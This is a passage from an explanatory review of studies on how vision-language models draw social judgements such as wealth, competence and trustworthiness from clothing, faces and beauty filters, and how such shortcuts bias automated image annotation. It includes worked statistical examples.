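In the remaining task, the model sees one portrait and chooses the person's annual salary from six brackets or their level of education from four. The prompt tells it to rely only on visual appearance and doesn't ask it to imitate anyone. The paper says an occupation accompanies the portrait, but the printed prompt contains none. Models tended to assign higher salaries to men than to women, and to white people than to most other groups. DeepSeek-VL2 repeated the same option so often that its answers were of little use.

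Average salary can hide differences. If a model puts half of one group in the top bracket and half in the bottom, and everybody in another group in the middle, the averages may agree. Chen and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. For each group $g$ they compare its distribution $p_g$ with the distribution $p$ for everyone. They first average the two,

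$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_g + p)$$

and then measure how far each is from that average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_g \| p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o p_g(o)\ln\frac{p_g(o)}{m(o)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{p(o)}{m(o)}$$

The sums run over the answer options $o$. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they have no answer in common. It measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so a high value for a group doesn't mean the model describes its members as poor.

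Ratios between divergences exaggerate the underlying differences in answers, because doubling the gap in answers makes the divergence about four times as large. For example, if a model puts 50% of one group and 40% of everyone in the higher of two brackets, the divergence is 0.0051. If it puts 60% of the group and 40% of everyone there, the divergence is 0.0201.

To see how much ordinary photographs add, Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions about VisBias, an older collection of unedited photographs. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, gathered the 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of gender, racial group and one of seven occupations. Clothes, poses and backgrounds vary. The table gives the divergences in thousandths. Chen and colleagues don't state the scale, but a value such as 19.43 would be impossible without scaling, Huang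 and colleagues label their own figures as multiplied by 1,000, and the unscaled results in Chen and colleagues' appendix are of a size consistent with this.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 7.47 | 4.17 | 4.02 | 0.82 |
| Male | 11.69 | 4.74 | 7.05 | 0.83 |
| White | 6.84 | 2.62 | 9.54 | 0.50 |
| Black | 19.43 | 3.93 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
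| Asian | 12.58 | 3.05 | 7.52 | 2.13 |
| Latino | 11.53 | 4.72 | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.82 | 2.10 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

For salary, every value is lower when only the face varies. The figure for Black people falls by 80%, from 19.43 to 3.93. If there were only two salary brackets and the answers split about evenly, the gap would shrink from about 20 percentage points to about 9. Much of the apparent racial difference in ordinary photographs may therefore come from what surrounds the face. The education results are less consistent, with higher values in FOCUS for three of the five racial groups.

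The 80% shouldn't be read as the share due to context, because the collections contain different people in different jobs. VisBias includes basketball players and firefighters, which FOCUS doesn't, and lacks teachers. Basketball players are a particular problem for a salary question because a model may recognise them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Gemini model's descriptions of these photographs included the names of the NBA stars Embiid and Nowitzki. A model that recognises either player has very good reason to pick the bracket above $100,000, which would raise the divergence without any stereotype about race or inference from a jersey.

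The low FOCUS values are also close to what noise can produce. Suppose that race made no difference and that the answers were independent draws. A group of $n$ images out of $N$, with $k$ answer options in use, would still show an average divergence of roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 96 images per racial group, 480 in total and six brackets, this comes to 5.2 thousandths, which is higher than the value for any of the five racial groups in the FOCUS salary column. The true noise level must be lower, since all groups share the same 48 photographs, but it isn't zero, because mirroring a photograph changed the salary answer in 18% of cases. For VisBias, the same formula gives 3.6 thousandths, well below the salary values. The table is therefore decent evidence that Gemini's salary answers varied with something in the uncontrolled photographs, but weak evidence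 that they varied with race in the controlled ones.

The average gaps are a better test of robustness than the divergences, because they can be positive or negative. Their confidence intervals excluded zero in four of the eight combinations of model and question for race, and in one of eight for gender. Chen and colleagues present the divergences as robust because their intervals exclude zero in all eight combinations, but this is weak evidence, since a divergence can't be negative and almost any two samples differ a little.

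A check with a second image editor, from OpenAI, is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. For Gemini's salary answers, the divergences measured with the two editors' images differed by an average of up to 44 thousandths. The paper calls differences like this small, but the values in the FOCUS salary column are all below 5 thousandths. However, the check used only 20 images per occupation from each editor, so noise would be severe.

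A cleaner experiment would start from one set of photographs and vary the face separately from the clothing and room. The researcher would edit each photograph to show several faces in the original outfit and room, then the same faces in a different outfit and room. The researcher could then compare the two effects on the same scale and test whether a suit improves a model's judgement of a Black woman as much as its judgement of a white man.

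### How incidental details distort a bias score

Hirota and colleagues provide a partial test, because they alter the surroundings within one collection of photographs. They asked six models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and "Can this person become a teacher?", with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as options. Their bias score is the share of men who get a "yes" minus the share of women. They recomputed the score after masking some of the objects, blurring the background, shifting the colours or changing the brightness. In a separate study, they confirmed that people could still recognise the gender of everyone in the altered pictures.

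Weakly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166% on one of the collections, and blacking out 10% of the objects changed another model's score by 41%. Even strong changes in brightness mostly moved scores by less than 10%. Brightness is a useful comparison because lighting was the feature that predicted gender least well in the classifier test. If any damage to an image changed the scores this much, the brightness changes should have done so too.

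The percentages can make small changes look large because they are relative to the original score, which can be tiny. The researchers excluded scores below 0.005, but a rise from 0.006 to 0.016 is still a 167% change, even though it is only one percentage point. The changes in rank are easier to interpret. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers masked objects, so its apparent fairness depended on which objects happened to be in the photographs.

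Hirota and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be entirely free of such features. Many of the features have no labels, so nobody can balance them across genders, and generated images add the generator's own biases. The team avoided generative editing because of those added biases, an objection that also applies to PAIRS and FOCUS. Blurring and masking create a different problem, since the resulting images no longer look like photographs someone would take.

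Their recommendation is to publish a bias score together with its sensitivity to incidental changes. They regard a model with a score of 0.05 that changes by 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a single number,

$$\beta = \text{Bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average relative change and $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. With $\Delta$ as a fraction and $\alpha = 1$, however, the first model gets 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the formula prefers the less stable one. It agrees with the researchers' own example only if $\alpha$ is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids having to choose.

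### Facial shape and competence

Developers know to watch for bias based on race and gender. Facial shape gets less attention, although people readily judge some faces as more competent or trustworthy than others. Psychologists generally regard these impressions as errors because they have little or no relation to what the person is like.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials to test whether language models share the human error of judging character from faces. Most of the experiments used computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research. In that research, psychologists had people rate many faces, then used a statistical model to identify which features of shape and texture went with high ratings. They could then morph a single face to look more or less competent, without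 any cues from clothing, background or biography.

For the main test, the researchers took three pairs of versions from each of ten such faces. The two versions in a pair were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the features that people associate with competence. Each model judged the 30 pairs 20 times, choosing the more competent face in half the trials and the more incompetent one in the other half. The researchers also asked the models to make three decisions: whom to hire as president of a large university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often the models made the choice that the human ratings predict; chance is 50%.

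| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, most similar pairs | Hiring and investment, all pairs | Hiring and investment, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o and reasons better, followed facial shape more closely, especially in its decisions. The other two newer models also did so in their decisions, though Claude's judgements of competence followed facial shape about as closely as GPT-4o's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. These results can't establish how those models behave, but they give a reason to test them, because greater capability didn't remove the bias in this generation. Whether asking for reasoning in the prompt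 can help is a separate question.

The remaining experiments used only GPT-4o. It chose the expected face as more trustworthy in 72.7% of trials, and in 97% when the faces differed most. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, face arrest for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme, it picked the less trustworthy-looking one 68.7% of the time. The researchers had started with a larger pool of accusations and dropped those the model refused to answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would refuse such questions in general. GPT-4o also chose a rhesus monkey that people had rated as nice over one they had rated as mean in 66% of trials, which makes it less likely that the model had simply memorised ratings of the human faces.

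The model had only two faces to go on when it made the hiring decisions, so any consistent preference had to come from them. The best answer would have been to refuse or to say that a face is no basis for choosing a university president. The experiment can't show how much a competent-looking face would affect the decision if each candidate also had a CV. GPT-5's results in Chen and colleagues' salary task suggest that the effect could be much smaller, though that task varied race and gender, and facial shape may have a different effect.

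Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models may exaggerate the human bias. They estimate that people would choose the expected face in 62.7% of the competence trials, against GPT-4o's 87.8%. No one gave people the same forced choices, however. The estimate comes from an earlier study in which participants rated the faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings with Thurstone's law of comparative judgement. In its simplest form, the law says that the probability of choosing face A over face B is

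$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average impressions of the two faces, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in each judgement, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

People's choice rate of 62.7% corresponds to 0.32 inside the brackets, and the model's 87.8% corresponds to 1.17, about 3.6 times as much. Because of the noise term, this could mean either that the perceived difference in competence is 3.6 times as large for the model as for people, or that the difference is the same and the model's answers are 3.6 times as consistent. The second possibility is quite plausible, because the human ratings come from many people who disagree, while the 600 trials are repeated answers from one model. The same caveat applies to another comparison in the paper, in which facial features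 explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's own nine-point ratings and under 4% of the variation in people's.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They say the comparison isn't an exact replication, call their figures demonstrations, and leave open how much of the gap comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers. The distinction hardly matters to someone who uses a model to label a large set of images. Some of the errors made by a mixed group of human annotators cancel out, but a model that makes the same small error every time will produce a large systematic one.

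In one respect, GPT-4o was also less like people than the title suggests. Human raters often judged the most extreme "competent" faces to be less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o's ratings kept rising up to the most extreme faces. GPT-4o therefore followed the researchers' statistical dimension more closely than the people whose ratings had defined it did. The newer models were more like people in this respect, with some less consistent on the most distant pairs than on the middle ones.

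None of the paper's 13 experiments tested whether an instruction could correct the model's judgements from faces. If anything, the prompts encouraged such judgements by telling the model to rely on its instincts when it was uncertain. Removing that instruction would be an obvious first step. The discussion mentions direct instructions as one remedy that may help, along with further training and leaving faces out of important decisions altogether.

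### Beauty filters

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of 462 real people with copies of the same photographs altered by the beauty filter of a popular selfie app. All the people had identical clothing, neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. Human raters found 96% of them more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

Seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters answered 91 forced-choice questions about each image. The questions covered occupations, character traits and circumstances such as wealth. As in StylisticBias, each model answered each question 12 times per image. A question counted as biased if the answers for filtered and unfiltered faces differed significantly.

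On average, the models showed such a difference on 83.8% of the questions. (The abstract gives 86.2%, but the individual models' results average 83.8%.) For 33 pairs of good and bad traits, such as trustworthy or untrustworthy, the average was 92.6%, and in nearly all of those cases the filtered face got the better trait. This is the halo effect that psychologists have long described in people, who tend to assume attractive people are also honest, clever and happy. All seven models reacted more strongly to the filter on women's faces than on men's.

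On five questions about wealth, the answers differed in 85.7% of cases, and four of the models changed their answers on all five. These percentages count the questions the filter affected but don't measure the size of the effect. With 462 people and 12 answers per image, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The signed bias shift that Kolli and colleagues report would be more useful for comparing the effects of a beauty filter and a suit.

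The models also may not have responded to attractiveness itself. A filter may smooth the skin and make a person look younger or more made-up, and a model could react to any of those changes. Gulati and colleagues found that earlier human raters didn't perceive gender or race differently after filtering, but this doesn't rule out a change in perceived age. The results don't cover the leading commercial models, because the owners of the face photographs don't allow researchers to send the images to such services.

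Both images show the same person, so if a model is asked about actual wealth and answers "poor" for the original and "wealthy" for the filtered version, at least one answer is wrong. If the question is about perceived wealth, both answers could be right, because people might also think the filtered face looks richer. The human ratings that came with the photographs cover attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness, femininity and unusualness, but not wealth, so they can't show whether people see that difference.

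## Why models learn these shortcuts

Kolli and colleagues measured how much changing a person's clothes changes a model's answers, but they didn't try to explain why. Researchers have proposed three causes: training images whose captions pair suits with success, human stereotypes in text, and questions that require an answer even when the image doesn't contain one. There is evidence for all three, though most of it concerns gender. None of the studies below traces the link between suits and wealth back to training data.

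### Captions that pair people with roles

Suppose a stock photograph of a man in a suit has the caption "successful businessman". CLIP can lower its training error by using any visible feature that helps it match the photograph to this caption, whether or not the man is successful. The suit helps if suits are more common in pictures with such captions than in others.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how much of a model's gender bias such pairings can explain. They used detection software and classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women and how often men. They then measured whether a CLIP model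 trained on the collection placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit from the caption figures explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words in the model's gender associations, depending on the test photographs.

CLIP learned from this collection, so most of the pattern probably came from it, though retraining CLIP on altered captions would be a stronger test. The finding concerns social judgements, but only about gender. The equivalent results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions were paired with pictures of non-white people.

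The study also provides limited evidence about wealth. "Management" was among the topics most associated with white men and "poverty/hunger" among those most associated with Black women, although "luxury cars" was also among those for Latino men. These topics come from new descriptions that another vision-language model wrote, so they may partly reflect that model's stereotypes. Because the descriptions mention clothes such as blazers, researchers could use them to count how often suits appear alongside words for wealth, but Girrbach and colleagues didn't do this.

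### Stereotypes in text

A language model could also learn to associate suits with wealth from text. Lee's necklace test suggests this, since a written description of a blazer was enough to raise the estimated price.

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, with its vision-language version. Both models wrote stories, the text-only model after receiving a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman" and the vision-language model after receiving a picture instead. The gender bias score was 21.43 for the text-only model and 27.32 for the vision-language model, so by this measure most of the bias was there without any images. The paper suggests that pictures trigger stereotypes more effectively than explicit statements, or that training on images adds further bias. The comparison can't separate these explanations because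 it changes both the model and the kind of cue. Also testing the vision-language model with the written sentence would have helped to separate them.

Models also seem less able to avoid bias with images than with text. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a test set for education, found that GPT-4o was close to neutral when given written descriptions of people, but bias returned when it was given images, particularly on race, health and socioeconomic status.

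In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) ran a much larger comparison with 23 open models. They started from BBQ, a set of written questions about pairs of people, with too little context to settle the answer. In one, a person on welfare and a well-off person have both given interviews about an economic downturn. The researchers generated pictures of such pairs and matched the two people on age, gender and race, unless the test was about one of these traits. The models could choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown", which was always correct.

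The models answered "unknown" less often with pictures than with text, by an average of 29 percentage points. When asked about the relevant differences in the pictures, they identified them with 90% to 95% accuracy. When they picked a person, they made the stereotypical choice about three quarters of the time, compared with half for random guessing. These results cover seven kinds of social judgement, including socioeconomic status.

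BBQ's written questions have been public since 2022, so models may have learned to answer "unknown" to that kind of question in particular, which could explain some of the gap. The three-quarters figure is harder to dismiss. It shows that the models have learned human stereotypes, but not whether they learned them from text or from captioned images.

### Questions that force a guess

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) shows how much a model's answer can depend on the question. The researchers generated images of people in 15 occupations with the face hidden or turned away, and a human checker discarded any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male or female" in one word, the same models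 called every firefighter and nearly every waiter male.

A forced choice can turn even a modest statistical difference into the same answer every time. Take an invented population of 1,000 people in which 10% are wealthy, and suppose that 50% of the wealthy and 20% of everyone else wear suits. That gives 50 wealthy people in suits and 180 others in suits, so

$$P(\text{wealthy} \mid \text{suit}) = \frac{50}{50 + 180} \approx 0.22$$

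Seeing a suit raises the probability that a person is wealthy from 10% to about 22%, so the label "wealthy" would still be wrong for about 78% of the people in suits. Of the 770 people without suits, 50 (6.5%) are wealthy.

A model might be shown one person in a suit and one without, and asked which of them is wealthy. If it always picks the person more likely to be wealthy, it will pick the suit wearer in 100% of pairs, although the probabilities differ by only 15 percentage points. Neither person is wealthy in 73% of these pairs, and the suit wearer alone is wealthy in just 20%.

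Random sampling barely softens this. If exactly one of the two is wealthy, the odds that it's the person in the suit are

$$\frac{0.217 \times 0.935}{0.065 \times 0.783} \approx 4$$

A model that sampled its answers at these odds would choose the suit 80% of the time, but at the low temperature Kolli and colleagues used, it would choose the suit almost every time. This is one reason GPT-5's 92% preference in Chen and colleagues' paired portraits is not a reliable measure of how large a difference the model detects between the two groups.

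### The objection from real correlations

Some people would say that none of this is bias. In the example, a person in a suit is more than three times as likely to be wealthy as a person without one, so a model that ignored the suit would discard useful information.

This is correct as far as probabilities go. Suppose an annotator only wants to know how many people in the collection are wealthy, and has measured the link between suits and wealth in that collection. Counting each person in a suit as 5/23 of a wealthy person and everyone else as 5/77 gives

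$$230 \times \tfrac{5}{23} + 770 \times \tfrac{5}{77} = 50 + 50 = 100$$

which is the right total.

But the objection doesn't justify calling everyone in a suit wealthy. That would label 230 people wealthy when only 100 are, and the labels would be right for 77% of the population. Labelling nobody wealthy would be right for 90%. So a model that used the correlation well, and was free to answer "not wealthy", would give that answer for the man in the suit. If the model has to choose between "wealthy" and "poor", "wealthy" can be the better option and still be false for 78% of the people given that label, because most people may be neither.

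The correlation also has to hold where the model is used. A model learns from the pictures people post and the captions they write, and someone illustrating an article about wealth may well choose a picture of someone in a suit. If 90% of the wealthy people in the training images wore suits instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged, the probability that someone in a suit is wealthy would be 33% in the training data but still 22% in the population. In a collection of hotel staff photographs, that probability might be close to zero.

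Models' guesses don't always follow real statistics. About 92% of American hairdressers are women, yet the four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers whose gender was hidden. For babysitters, 93% of whom are women, they guessed "male" 72% to 97% of the time. The images were synthetic and the figures faceless, so American employment statistics aren't a perfect benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain a complete reversal. One model's written reasoning about a florist included the statement that flower shops are typically associated with women, but its guess was still "male". These results don't show that the link between suits and wealth is similarly distorted, but they do mean that a defender of the model has to measure the real correlation rather than assume that the model has learned it.

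Relying on a suit is therefore defensible when the target is perceived wealth, or when the output is a probability and someone has checked the link between suits and wealth in the relevant population. It's an error when the output is a statement of fact about one person's finances. If the label affects a loan or a job, it is also objectionable regardless of its accuracy, because an applicant in worn clothes would be disadvantaged by what is true of other people on average. Most of the forced-choice tests described so far require one of two words rather than a probability, so the critics have the better case on actual wealth.

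### The visual signal and the language prior

Engineers have often blamed a model's mistakes about images on its language prior, meaning the answer it would favour from the words alone. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) tested this explanation in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, using questions about the colours, materials and states of objects. None of the questions involved a social judgement.

They asked three models questions such as whether a jacket is leather, using 3,597 cases in which the correct answer was "no". For each, they recorded how strongly the model favoured "yes" with the real image, and again with a plain grey image:

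$$\delta_{\text{vis}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}) - \text{logit}(\text{no} \mid \text{image})$$

$$\delta_{\text{prior}} = \text{logit}(\text{yes} \mid \text{grey}) - \text{logit}(\text{no} \mid \text{grey})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. The correlation with wrong answers was 0.76 to 0.84 for $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ but only 0.07 to 0.18 for $\delta_{\text{prior}}$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal explains these errors better than the language prior does.

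The first correlation is much less impressive than it looks. In this test, a model answers "yes" whenever $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ is above zero, so $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ was bound to correlate with the answer. $\delta_{\text{vis}}$ also includes any effect of the language prior, because the model still reads the question when it has an image.

The low correlations for the grey image are more informative, since they show that the model's preference without a picture is a poor predictor of which mistakes it will make with one. For colours, though, words with a stronger prior did attract more errors (a correlation of 0.42), while for materials there was no relationship (0.03). Zhang and colleagues also reduced false answers about colour by 12 to 17 percentage points with a correction based on the prior, but the same correction had no effect for materials in two of the three models.

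One could run a similar test on the man in the suit by comparing the logits for "wealthy" and "poor", but a grey image would be a risky baseline. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias, found that a blank image made every model favour men on one measure, although four of them favoured women with the full image and with no image. A photograph of the same man in a sweatshirt would be a better comparison, because the prompt's own bias towards "wealthy" would largely cancel out.

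In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a social bias using a word in the prompt as the cue. They asked whether a photograph contained, for example, a female nurse, and then swapped the gender in the question. They copied part of a layer's activations (its internal numbers) from one run into the other to estimate how much that layer contributed to the change in the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, the later language layers had the largest effect. That isn't surprising, since the change was in the prompt, and it doesn't show where a model processes a visual cue such as a suit.

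Zhao and colleagues attribute about a quarter to three quarters of the effect to LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, depending on the model size and dataset. But the encoder runs before the model processes the question, so swapping a word in the question can't change the encoder's activations. The percentages may therefore partly measure something other than the gender cue.

### Clothing colour and gender inside the model

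Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked at gender cues in the image itself. They converted the vector for each piece of the image into a form they could compare with the model's vectors for words, and found the 20 nearest words on a balanced list of male and female terms. Their score for image token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

where $k$ is 20 and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. The score for a whole image averages the 5% of tokens with the strongest association in either direction.

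In one experiment, the researchers changed only the colour of a construction worker's hat or a nurse's scrubs. A pink hat roughly halved the male association in Qwen2-VL. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association compared with blue ones. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to showing a clothing shortcut inside a model, and it concerns a social judgement. But the published colour results cover only the internal scores, so they don't show whether the model's answers changed too.

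A separate experiment suggests that these internal associations affect answers. When the researchers removed a "gender direction" from the image tokens at one middle layer, the share of nurses that the model called female fell from 65% to 30%. For preschool teachers it fell from 60% to 40%, a change of only four images out of 20.

The scores also help explain why the model guesses "male". For occupations such as florist and hairdresser, the female association rose through the middle layers and then dropped sharply near the output, while male associations persisted. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed a milder form of the same pattern, so the model seems to have learned it mainly in its initial training.

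When the researchers gave the model the names of female-dominated occupations without an image, the female association grew stronger in the layers closer to the output. They infer that the gender associations originate in the image encoder, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the collapse happens in the language model's own layers as it processes the image. The result shows that the model handles an image of a florist differently from the word "florist". The same method would work with lists of words for wealth and poverty, so suits would be a natural next test.

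### Larger models and different training data

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 CLIP-type models to see whether scale removes shortcuts. They measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, such as blonde men in the hair-colour test. The table shows how strongly this correlated with model size and training-set size. ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, is included for comparison.

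| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models recognise more objects, but they aren't reliably better at identifying a car when the background and a nearby object are both misleading. In 26 comparisons where only model size varied, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times, but on the cars it did better 12 times and worse 13 times. Size helped much more when the surroundings matched the car than when they conflicted with it, which suggests that larger models use context more, whether or not it's relevant.

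Better training data looks more promising, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similarly large unfiltered dataset. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, even though the two sets of models also differ in architecture. In the same table, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on the cars, but those trained on the filtered data did better on hair colour, with 81.1% against 52.7%. Filtering may therefore remove some shortcuts and leave others.

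These tests concern cars and hair colour. For social associations, filtering training data for quality may even increase bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured how closely 131 CLIP models associated different races, genders and ages with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training data was the strongest predictor of bias, while the number of parameters and the amount of data had no significant effect. Bias was highest in models trained on the DFN family of filtered datasets, one of which produced the best hair-colour results in Sarridis and colleagues' study.

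Part of that result may reflect ordinary knowledge. Ghate and colleagues' regression combined the social tests with eight tests, out of 26, that compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, so a model that has learned that people prefer flowers to insects would count as more biased. Still, the filters select images that match their captions well, and there's no reason that should remove a stereotype the image and caption share. The study didn't test socioeconomic status.

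Among models that produce text, larger size has helped in some families but not in others. In Rezaei and colleagues' tests, switching from text to images reduced Qwen2.5-VL's share of "unknown" answers by 25 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and by only 10 at 72 billion. The largest drop, 52 points, was in the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5. Results for newer releases are also mixed. Appearance affected Gemma-4's answers less than Gemma-3's, but GPT-5's answers tracked facial shape more closely than GPT-4o's. An annotator who switches to a larger or newer model therefore has to repeat the test on the question at hand.

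## How the shortcuts distort automated annotation

Researchers usually combine thousands of photo labels into a percentage or a comparison between groups. Errors in individual labels matter less if they cancel out, but errors from a shortcut often don't. If one group wears suits more often than another, a model that treats suits as evidence of wealth will make that group look richer, whether or not it is.

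### A false difference between two groups

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups 20% of the people are wealthy, but 60% of group A and only 20% of group B wear suits in their photographs. A model labels 70% of the people in suits and 10% of everyone else as wealthy. It therefore reports

$$\text{Group A: } 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

$$\text{Group B: } 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

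The share of wealthy people appears to be 24 percentage points higher in group A, although the true shares are equal. This false gap is the difference in how often the groups wear suits (0.4) multiplied by the difference in how often the model labels people with and without suits as wealthy (0.6). If the codebook defined the label as perceived wealth, some or all of that gap could be real.

Differential error is labelling error that is more frequent, or in a different direction, for some groups than for others. A model can produce it while applying the same rule to everybody, as the model in the example does. A test like Chen and colleagues', which changes people's faces but keeps their clothes, would therefore find no bias in that model.

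Now suppose the researcher tells the model not to use clothing as evidence, and the share of people in suits whom it labels wealthy falls from 70% to 30%. The model then labels 22% of group A and 14% of group B wealthy, so the gap shrinks to 8 points. Group A's estimate is now off by 2 points instead of 26, but group B's, which was 2 points too high, is now 6 points too low.

The table shows how this happens in a hypothetical case where wealthy people in each group wear suits as often as everyone else, so the labels carry no information about who is wealthy.

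| | Wrongly labelled wealthy | Wealthy people missed | Reported wealthy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no instruction | 36.8% | 10.8% | 46% | 52.4% |
| Group B, no instruction | 17.6% | 15.6% | 22% | 66.8% |
| Group A, with instruction | 17.6% | 15.6% | 22% | 66.8% |
| Group B, with instruction | 11.2% | 17.2% | 14% | 71.6% |

The first estimate for group B was close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The instruction reduced one kind and slightly increased the other, so they no longer balanced. This made the estimate worse, even though more of the group's labels were correct.

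If the model followed the instruction perfectly, the rate for people in suits would fall to 10%, the same as for everyone else. The false gap would disappear, but the estimate for both groups would be 10%, half the true share. If the instruction overshot and the rate fell to 5%, group B would look richer by 2 points. To judge whether an instruction has improved the data, the researcher therefore needs to know how far each group's estimate is from the truth, not just whether the gap has shrunk.

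### Why high accuracy doesn't rule it out

The labels in that example are poor, and anyone who checked them against known cases would notice. A much more accurate model can still produce a false finding. Write $F_+$ for the share of a group that the model wrongly labels wealthy and $F_-$ for the share it wrongly labels not wealthy. Then

$$\text{reported share} = \text{true share} + F_+ - F_-$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - F_+ - F_-$$

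Accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in the estimated share of wealthy people depends on the difference between the two. Suppose 20% of each group is wealthy and the model labels 90% of each group correctly, but all its mistakes in group A are false positives and all its mistakes in group B are false negatives. It will label 30% of group A and 10% of group B as wealthy. Checking accuracy separately for each group wouldn't reveal the problem, because both figures are 90%.

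That is the worst case, but even a weak shortcut can create a smaller false gap. Suppose the model recognises every wealthy person, and its only mistake is to label one in five non-wealthy people in suits as wealthy. Its average accuracy is 93.6%, yet it labels 29.6% of group A and 23.2% of group B as wealthy, a false gap of 6.4 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so the false gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

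Labelling more photographs makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. In a collection as large as the 1.2 million climate-related images that Prasse and colleagues drew on, even a false gap of half a point could look like a firm result.

Errors that occur at the same rates in both groups do less harm to a comparison. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another are wealthy, and in both groups the model identifies 80% of wealthy people correctly and mislabels 10% of the rest as wealthy. It then labels 31% and 17% of the groups as wealthy. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14, but the errors don't create a false gap or reverse a real one. But a researcher would have to show that the error rates are equal, and the uneven distribution of suits is a good reason to doubt it.

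Tests on real and simulated data also show that mostly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) warns researchers who annotate video about the same problem.

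Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, found a case in which the most accurate setup gave the wrong answer. They had GPT-4o-mini label the sentiment of characters in 900 short clips from the television series *Friends*, then tested whether main characters expressed each sentiment more often than supporting ones. According to the human labels, the odds of a negative sentiment were about 31% higher for main characters. The setup that agreed best with the human labels put the odds about 35% lower for main characters, a statistically significant result. A simpler, less accurate classifier got the direction right but greatly exaggerated the effect.

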